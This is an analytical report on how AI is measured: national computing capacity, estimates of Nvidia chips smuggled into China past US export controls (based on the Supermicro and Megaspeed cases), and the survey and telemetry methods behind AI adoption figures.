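Reading the OECD's figures as computing capacity can rank countries in reverse order. Suppose a private company in one country runs 100,000 H100s for its own research, but no cloud provider has a region there. By the OECD's method, that country has nothing. A second country has one cloud zone with a few A100s for rent, so 100% of its zones get the top grade. A third has 20 zones, half of them with thousands of modern chips, and scores 50%.

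The OECD's count for the United States excludes Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, because it isn't a public cloud. It also excludes Stargate Abilene, the second-largest by computing capacity, because it belongs to Oracle, which the OECD hasn't yet added to its list of providers.

The method still serves its purpose. A university or small company can't rent time on a private cluster, so a local cloud zone with suitable chips matters more to them than a large private cluster. A government can also use the method to see which chips are within its jurisdiction and open to the public. Anyone with an account can repeat the queries and get the same answer, which isn't true of an estimate that depends on analysts' reports. The OECD plans to add data on energy consumption and data-centre capacity, which would help measure scale.

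Most countries import their chips, so customs records offer another way to track them, though an imprecise one. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), written by US Federal Reserve economists in their own names, took this approach. American imports under the customs code for graphics processors were far smaller than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because most chips cross the border inside servers or on circuit boards. The economists therefore used three broader codes, which also include products unrelated to AI.

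Countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined, but they put most of it under different codes. Worldwide trade under the three codes reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65% from a year earlier. That is good evidence of a boom, but the codes cover a mix of hardware, so the dollar totals can't be reliably converted into numbers of chips.

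### Plain buildings and private contracts

Satellite images are of little help when a building has no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI gives the example of Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI is also least confident in its chip sales estimates for Amazon, so neither dataset is much use for correcting the other. It expects such buildings to become less common as chips draw more power in the same space and need stronger cooling.

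Even a perfect count of the chips at a site doesn't show who is using them. A cloud company may divide a campus among several customers, and the contract for each building is often secret. These arrangements can also change faster than new sites are built. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a large amount of capacity passed from one leading developer to another with no change visible to satellites. The estimates of use at the end of 2025 predate that deal, so they are now out of date for both companies.

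### China

For China, the sales data are better than the site data. Nvidia designed versions of its chips for Chinese customers, such as the H800 and the H20, in response to American export rules, so Epoch AI can treat nearly all sales of those versions as sales to China. It adds the A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2022 before the rules took effect, and all of Huawei's AI chips, since there is no sign of significant sales abroad. The resulting figure covers the whole country's legal and domestic supply but doesn't show how much belongs to Alibaba, ByteDance or any other company.

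Huawei's most important AI chip is the Ascend 910C, which has a capacity of about 0.76 H100e. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Together they have a capacity of about 690,000 H100e, less than half that of Colossus 2 alone. Huawei had also sold about 600,000 of the weaker 910B.

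Finding where those chips are is much harder. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain many powerful chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Estimating the campus's capacity from its floor space or number of buildings would have badly overstated it.

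Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were moving when the satellite took the picture. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of the first to June 2025, the second to May 2026 and the third to August 2026, and gives December as the expected start of the fourth.

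The three working buildings use an estimated 170 MW of IT power. This estimate assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported average for the surrounding district. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate alone would give a range of only 58,000 to 113,000, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from the chips and how fully they occupy the buildings.

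Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Later in November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.48 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Its share is higher when measured by IT power, at 14%, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. Comparing Chinese and American sites by power, as news reports often do, makes the gap look less than half as large as it is.

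A site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, may be larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, all from Ascend 910C chips, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses them. The two sites are among the largest in China and would together have about 267,000 of these chips. That is 29% of the number Huawei had sold by March, so most of China's best domestic chips are somewhere else.

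De Soyres and colleagues faced the same problem when they charted computing capacity by country. Their data came from the retired GPU clusters database, and they warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and "should be interpreted as lower-bound estimates". They left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information. To protect its sources, the public version of the database withheld the names of Chinese clusters and rounded their specifications to one significant figure, so outsiders couldn't check individual entries.

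Lower bounds are harmless on their own but misleading when used to calculate a ratio. If the database contained 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, a true American lead of five to one would appear as ten to one. The economists' chart may well show the correct country in the lead, but it can't show how large that lead is.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI counts that capacity as belonging to the foreign cloud company. Its figure for China's legal and domestic supply therefore leaves out these rented chips. The figure also leaves out chips smuggled into China, for which Epoch AI began publishing a separate estimate in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

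## Chips smuggled past export controls

Trackers count a chip as smuggled if someone physically moved it into China in violation of American export controls. The world total already includes these chips, because Nvidia reported the revenue when it sold them to the first buyer. An estimate of smuggling therefore changes how trackers divide computing capacity among countries without changing the total.

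News stories about smuggled chips often also mention chips that were not smuggled, or may not have been. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, was legal to sell there for most of its history. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysian data centres never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e in this way, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. A chip that an inspector expected to find but didn't could be in China, in a warehouse or in some other country.

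In November 2026, CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Those chips count as smuggled in this sense only if they later went to China.

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025. It lifted the H20 restriction that July, but China then limited imports of the chip. A later US rule allows licensed exports of the more powerful H200. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the rule could allow as many as a million chips in all. Because H200s that were illegal to export to China in 2025 can now be sent there under licence, measured smuggling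 could fall even if the number of chips entering China does not.

Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or around 750 H100s at about 16,000 units each. Chips supplied in breach of this rule are still outside China, and the estimates of smuggling don't include them.

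### Two cases dominate the allegations

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with a table of cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists have made public, excluding attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two cases account for 89% of that capacity.

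The larger case involves the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. Epoch AI converts this sum into about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while the rest were roughly equal to H100s:

40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100e

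If none of the chips had been B200s, the same number would have come to only 80,000 H100e. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China. It alleges only in general terms that most of what the intermediary company ordered went there.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the remaining 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as diverted or missing. The 50,000 figure is the difference between the two counts, and the claim that the chips went to China is still an allegation.

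Dollar values in smuggling cases are hard to compare because smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is based on the manufacturer's price, about $31,000 a chip, while one broker's order of 2,400 chips was worth $120 million, or $50,000 each.

### From allegations to a total

The rest of the calculation has a simple form:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

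Epoch AI assumes the reports are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61 to 94%. Its central value for the detection rate is 25%, with an interval of 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. The central values give 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's own median from this method is much lower, at 530,000, mainly because Epoch discounts the two big cases separately. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers and up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000 before the general discount of 80%.

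| Detection rate | All allegations at full size | Supermicro and Megaspeed at their midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 H100e | 191,000 H100e |
| 25% | 900,000 H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 2.3 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |

The right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, but its median is somewhat below 610,000, probably because of the shapes of the ranges in the simulation. In either column, the total varies eightfold between the highest and lowest detection rates, so the result depends more on the assumed detection rate than on anything in the indictments.

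### What supports the detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. It argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender can also learn about earlier shipments, whereas a seizure at the border reveals only one shipment.

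That argument is reasonable for large schemes. Servers are expensive, few companies make them, and their sales leave invoices. But enforcement has few resources. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from just three reported cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

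A rate from tax or fraud research may also be a share of cases, whereas Epoch AI's formula requires the share of chips detected. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, nine with 1,000 chips each and one with 91,000. If investigators find only the largest, they have detected 10% of the schemes but 91% of the chips. Two cases dominate Epoch AI's table, so the share of chips detected could be well above 25% if these were the largest schemes, or well below it if several others of the same size remain hidden. In the simplest version of the calculation, a 25% rate implies undetected smuggling equal to almost five more cases as large as the Supermicro allegation.

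The rate also rises with time. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, but the charges came almost two and a half years later, so an estimate made in February 2026 would have left out the largest case in the table.

Comparing two independent searches would be a better way to estimate the detection rate. If reporters examined 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and traced 250 to schemes that prosecutors already knew about, prosecutors would have found roughly a quarter of the trade. The *Financial Times* came close to providing such a sample when it reported that over $1 billion of chips had entered China between April and July 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers. But Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers came through the scheme in the indictment.

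### The market inside China

Epoch AI's second method starts with the number of sellers. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year. It widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts.

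Epoch AI then multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, generally using CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would bring the total to about 146,000. The simulation can give much higher totals because a few very large vendors raise the average. One such vendor reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months of the H20 ban.

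This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It relies on what sellers told reporters about their business, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. The same chips can also be counted twice if one broker sells to another.

Epoch AI's final estimate averages random draws from the two methods, with more weight on the one that starts from allegations. The median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

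The bottom of that interval is higher than the bottom of either method's own interval (180,000 and 230,000) because a very low draw from one method is usually combined with a higher draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But the errors are partly related, since both methods draw on the same newspaper investigations and five small cases appear in both sets of evidence. A wider range, starting at around 200,000, is more suitable for a reader who doubts that the errors cancel out.

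### How far three estimates agree

An early IAPS study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found smuggling only "to a limited extent" but suggested it might grow. Two groups besides Epoch AI have since published estimates of its size. The table gives medians in H100e with 90% intervals. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure from a chip count.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
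| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | About 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates have too much in common for their similar totals to confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counts each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and their sales. All three rely on many of the same press reports, so if a newspaper's source exaggerated, all three are probably too high.

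The 2025 figures also depend heavily on the Supermicro case. ChinaTalk's median for that year rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, after the charges became public.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's count of chips for the two years is about 23% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk counts combined, but its total in H100e is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the newest generation, which fits the *Financial Times* report that B200s were the most sought after.

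CNAS's one piece of evidence from outside the press is a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. That implies a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and vendors may list goods they don't have. Still, the figure suggests that tens of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024 is more plausible than a few thousand.

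### What customs records add

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because the exporter has a strong reason to hide the goods from Malaysian customs, while the importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

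Trading partners' figures can differ for innocent reasons. CFR, an American think tank, explains that import values can include freight and insurance that export values leave out. But this usually adds only a few per cent, too little to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Goods that pass through a third place are a more serious problem. CFR notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally made American imports from China look larger than China's exports to the United States. If Malaysia recorded some servers as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong and China recorded them as Malaysian, their figures would differ even if nobody had lied.

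The two countries may also use different product codes for the same server, as the United States and Taiwan do. These explanations would be less convincing if the gap opened only when AI servers became valuable, or if it didn't appear for similar goods that need no licence.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled servers with the same prices and chip mix as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. At resale prices, the number would be a third to a half lower. These chips can't simply be added to the 282,000, because the gap may include the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips. The gap is better used as evidence that smuggling on one route could plausibly have reached the alleged scale.

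A rise in Malaysia's imports is weak evidence of chip smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was building many data centres, and the statistics don't separate AI servers from ordinary computers.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

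These records are stronger evidence than a seller's claim, but they cover very little of the alleged trade. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents name. That is very likely correct, but the records can't show how large the undercount is.

### Court cases since the estimate

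Courts have confirmed only a small part of the 282,000 H100 equivalents allegedly smuggled. In Epoch AI's table, a plea agreement supports the entry for a company called Hao Global, whose 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Those chips make up 0.6% of the total.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges. Sun's plea makes it more likely that the scheme was real, but a plea to conspiracy doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

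In a new case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If the prices and mix of chips were the same as in the Supermicro case, the servers would contain about 17,000 H100e, or 6% of the total in Epoch AI's table. If they were shipped before 2026, they are part of the smuggling that Epoch AI had assumed was still undetected.

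BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case, from March 2026, in which the FBI arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Epoch AI's table doesn't include it, and an order alone doesn't show that anything reached China.

Seizures are even harder to use. In June 2026, Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. They were worth $13 million, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). In October it stopped 30 more, worth about $12.1 million. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) reports that officials withheld the second shipment's destination and the maker of its chips, so nobody outside the investigation can say that it was going to China. Even if it was, the servers never arrived, so they don't belong in the total. A rise in seizures could mean more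 smuggling or better inspection.

### How Nvidia and governments have responded

Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", a claim that Tom's Hardware contrasted with China's black market. The company requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The figure of 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites comes from Nvidia's own inspections, so an independent count would be especially valuable.

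Malaysia's trade ministry said in July 2025 that it had found no evidence of illegal trade in AI chips (Kamel 2025, *MITI*). That month Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. On 10 November 2026, the trade minister said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. Singapore, which investigated Megaspeed in 2025, said its American counterparts had given it "limited information or assistance".

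The new American rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Singapore's government said it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

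Malaysia's trade ministry is also checking with customs whether any imported chips have since left the country. The check could narrow the range for Megaspeed, which now runs from none to 50,000 chips. If none of the missing chips went to China, the alleged total in Epoch AI's table would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e.

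## People and organisations that use AI, and deployments that go uncounted

A count of chips shows how much AI a country could run, but not how many people use it. The usual measure of use is adoption, the share of people or organisations that use AI, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI at some point but only 23% used it regularly.

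### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters who ask similar questions tend to get similar answers. NORC (2026), a research organisation, found in November 2025 that 38% of American adults had never used AI in their personal lives, so about 62% had, which is close to YouGov's figure.

Surveys get different answers when they word the question differently. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of adults said in February 2026 that they ever use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. But the 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used one, which also counted anyone who had tried a chatbot once and given up. Use therefore probably grew somewhat faster than the two figures suggest.

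Surveys disagree more about how often people use AI. About a quarter of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots daily. Yet Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that only 8% of adults used AI at least six days a week in March, based on polls by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos. People may say "daily" when they mean most days, but asking for the number of days makes them count. By August, Edelman's figure had risen to 19%. In October, Epoch AI changed the top answer to "5 or more days", which ended the six-day series.

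Estimates of use at work differ even more. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI in their work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's figure as 21%. Pew published a similar figure in October 2025, but a few months can't explain a 29-point gap. Gallup's 50% includes occasional users, and only 28% used AI at least a few times a week. Many occasional users may not have said yes to Pew.

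In the US Census Bureau's household survey for June 2025, 57% of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* explains this correctly but also says that 57% of Americans have used AI tools. If every household had two adults who decided independently whether to use AI, the household figure would reach 57% with only 34% of individuals using it. People who live together probably have similar habits, so the individual rate is likely higher than 34%, but the survey doesn't show by how much. The Bureau didn't release the results until April 2026.

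### The 53% and the 17.8%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years of its launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a figure of 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. The gap between the two figures does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

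The two figures most likely describe different populations. Microsoft's covers people aged 15 to 64 worldwide. Stanford HAI's summary doesn't name a population, but the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the same comparison with computers and the internet using surveys of working-age Americans.

The Index adds to the confusion by following the 53% with figures for individual countries, including 28.3% for the United States. The US figure matches Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025. In Microsoft's table for that period, the world average was 16.3%, and only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were above 53%. Readers who take the 53% as a world average would wrongly conclude that Americans use AI about half as much as everyone else. The Index also gives the Emirates 54%, which looks like a mistake because Microsoft has 64%.

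| | AI Index | Microsoft | Epoch AI and Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 53% | 17.8% | 50% |
| Population | Probably American adults | People aged 15–64 worldwide | American adults |
| Period | Within three years of launch | First quarter of 2026 | One week in March 2026 |
| Threshold | Not given in the summary | One visit to any of 19 AI tools | Any use of an AI service |
| Evidence | Probably surveys | Telemetry, scaled up | Answers from 2,021 people |

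Geography explains only part of the gap. Microsoft's figure for the United States in that quarter was 31.3%, about 22 points below 53%. A poll that Ipsos (2026) ran with Epoch AI in the same country and quarter also produced a higher figure than Microsoft's, by 19 points. Ipsos asked about a single week and included people over 64, who use AI less, and both choices should have made its figure lower than Microsoft's.

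The difference must therefore come from how the two organisations collect their data or which tools they include. Results from other American polls are also well above 31%, so Microsoft's figure for the United States is probably too low.

### How Microsoft calculates its figure

Misra and colleagues multiply three quantities:

AI user share ≈ share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

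They publish results by country but not the inputs, so the following example uses an invented country. Among its Windows users who share data with Microsoft, 40% visited an AI tool. Only 20% of its users share data, compared with a world average of 40%. When a country is below average in this way, Microsoft blends its figure with the world's average rate of AI use, here assumed to be 30%. This country's rate of sharing is half the average, so each figure gets half the weight:

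0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%

The country has 10 million active Windows devices, and Windows has 80% of the market for computers and tablets. That implies 12.5 million devices in all, or 0.5 for each of its 25 million people of working age. Microsoft rescales this ratio so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two countries have 0.05 and 0.95 devices per person, the invented country is halfway between them and gets 0.55:

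35% × 0.55 ≈ 19.3%

Finally, Microsoft adds phones. If the country's mobile web traffic is 0.8 times its desktop traffic, Microsoft assumes that 0.8 × 19.3%, or about 15.4%, of people use AI on a phone. Some people use both, so it subtracts the overlap that would occur if the two habits were unrelated:

19.3% + 15.4% − (19.3% × 15.4%) ≈ 31.7%

The two habits are almost certainly related, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, and they expect this to make the result slightly too high. In the example, though, the total would be only 19.3% if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer.

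The adjustment for phones can also make the result too low. It assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do their general web traffic, but a ratio based on web traffic may miss much of what people do in apps. The rescaling makes a country's result depend on other countries. If people elsewhere bought more computers, the invented country's score could fall even though nobody there had changed their behaviour.

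Blending matters most in the parts of Europe where the vast majority of users refuse to share data. It lowers the estimate in countries where people use AI more than the world average and raises it where they use AI less. AIport, a newsletter critical of the method, argues that blending undercounts adoption, which is true only of countries above the average.

### The 90-minute threshold

Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this threshold applies to all the activity Microsoft observes, and anyone who meets it counts as an AI user after a single visit to an AI tool. AIport instead takes the threshold to mean 90 minutes on AI tools, which would exclude most casual users.

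That reading fits Misra and colleagues' reason for the rule, that infrequent users could pull the figures down. People who seldom turn on their computers rarely use AI on them, so excluding these people raises the share of AI users among those who remain. Microsoft then applies that share to everyone with a device, including people like those it excluded. The rule is reasonable for someone who does most of their browsing on another device, but it overstates AI use among people who are rarely online at all.

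### China, Russia and Iran

According to AIport, official Chinese statistics put the share of the population using generative AI in 2025 at about 36.5%, compared with 16.3% in Microsoft's report. One reason for the gap is that the 19 tools Microsoft tracks include DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot but not ByteDance's Doubao, which reportedly has more than 100 million daily users.

Misra and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 20% of China's working-age population was about 195 million people, which implies a total of roughly 975 million. If all of Doubao's daily users were of working age and none used a tool on the list, including them would add about ten percentage points. Many of them probably use DeepSeek too, so the effect is smaller, but an app also has more weekly or monthly users than daily ones.

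Microsoft withdrew from the Russian market, which left it with little telemetry there. People in Russia, Iran and China use virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach foreign AI services, and a VPN can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Frankfurt. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest, with increases of 31% and 25% since the first half of 2025. With so little data, a change in who shares telemetry or uses a VPN could produce increases of that size without any change in AI use.

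### What telemetry does well

Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies, far more than any comparable poll, and don't depend on people's memories. They can also show a change within weeks. Misra and colleagues saw China's share rise from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. Even if both figures are too low, a rise that large is probably real, since most of the method's errors would have affected both in the same way.

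The data can also separate lack of access from lack of interest. In the 2025 estimates, 12% of working-age people in Zambia used AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access. In the 15 economies with the least internet access, an average of 23% of connected people used AI, slightly above the 20% elsewhere. This supports Misra and colleagues' view that access is the main obstacle, though people with internet access in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those without it.

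Microsoft's latest figures, published in September, are for the second quarter of 2026. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 17.8% to 18.8% worldwide and to 33.0% in the United States, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Its headline gives the global increase as 1%, but it is one percentage point, or about 6%. The report also gives the United Arab Emirates' share as 70.1%, which is the previous quarter's figure, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%. MediaPost headlined its American coverage *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The country had stayed in 21st place, but the share of Americans using AI had grown by 1.7 points.

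Microsoft has a commercial interest in these figures, since it sells AI products and its own Copilot is among the 19 tools. Misra and colleagues describe the United States and Denmark as "underperforming" for their income, which treats more AI use as the goal. Microsoft also uses the rankings in local publicity, such as a press release announcing that Switzerland "strengthens its position among leading AI nations" (Microsoft, 2026). None of this shows that anyone adjusted the numbers. Microsoft published its method and country results, and a company that wanted to flatter its home market would not have ranked the United States 21st. The interest is more likely to affect what Microsoft chooses to measure, because a count of visits makes AI look equally successful whether or not it helped the visitor.

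### Epoch AI's polls

Epoch AI's poll results depend on fewer assumptions. For the March wave, Epoch AI (2026) used an Ipsos panel whose members were recruited by postal address, so people couldn't volunteer to join. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The October poll's list of services included one that doesn't exist, and Ipsos removed everyone who claimed to have used it (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

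Polls can also cover things that telemetry does not record. In July, Ipsos (2026) asked workers how much they edit what AI produces and which tasks they give to AI instead of to people. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% of language model users felt they were growing too dependent on the models for answers.

The main weakness is that polls by different organisations can't be combined to show a trend. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) gives the same figure for AI platforms. Epoch AI and Ipsos had found 50% two months earlier. Rainie and Anderson's own figure had risen by 13 points since early 2025, or less than one point a month. Growth at that rate would explain only about two points of the 15-point difference between the polls.

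Even Epoch AI's own polls can mislead when compared over time. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey run with a different polling company, 3,382 of 5,660 participants (60%) had used AI in the past week. A chart joining this to the March result would show weekly use falling by ten points over a winter in which it almost certainly grew. The October wave began a monthly series that will keep the same core questions, which should make later changes easier to interpret.

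Polls also measure small groups of users imprecisely. In March, 3% of adults, about 60 of the people interviewed, had used Anthropic's Claude in the past week. Epoch AI later found that Claude was the only service in the poll with a statistically significant rise across three waves, from 3.0% to 4.3%, with a p-value of 0.045. If the results for the nine services were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test by luck. The rise may well be real, but the test is weak evidence for it.

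### Official surveys and the 88% of organisations

Statistical offices can reach people and firms that commercial pollsters miss, and they usually publish their definitions in detail. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's figures for the EU's five most populous countries in the second half of that year average 34% when weighted by population. The age groups and dates differ, but the similar results give Microsoft's method some support and suggest that its low figure for the United States has a cause specific to that country. One possible cause is that Americans use more Apple devices, since Microsoft has to assume that people who own them behave like Windows users.

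The AI Index reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and that 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or customer service. The figures come from McKinsey's annual survey on AI, which is separate from the survey on responsible AI that it ran with the Index team. A bank where three people in marketing write advertisements with a chatbot counts the same in these figures as one that has rebuilt every department around AI. The Index's figures for AI agents show how shallow adoption can be, with deployment in single-digit percentages in nearly every function.

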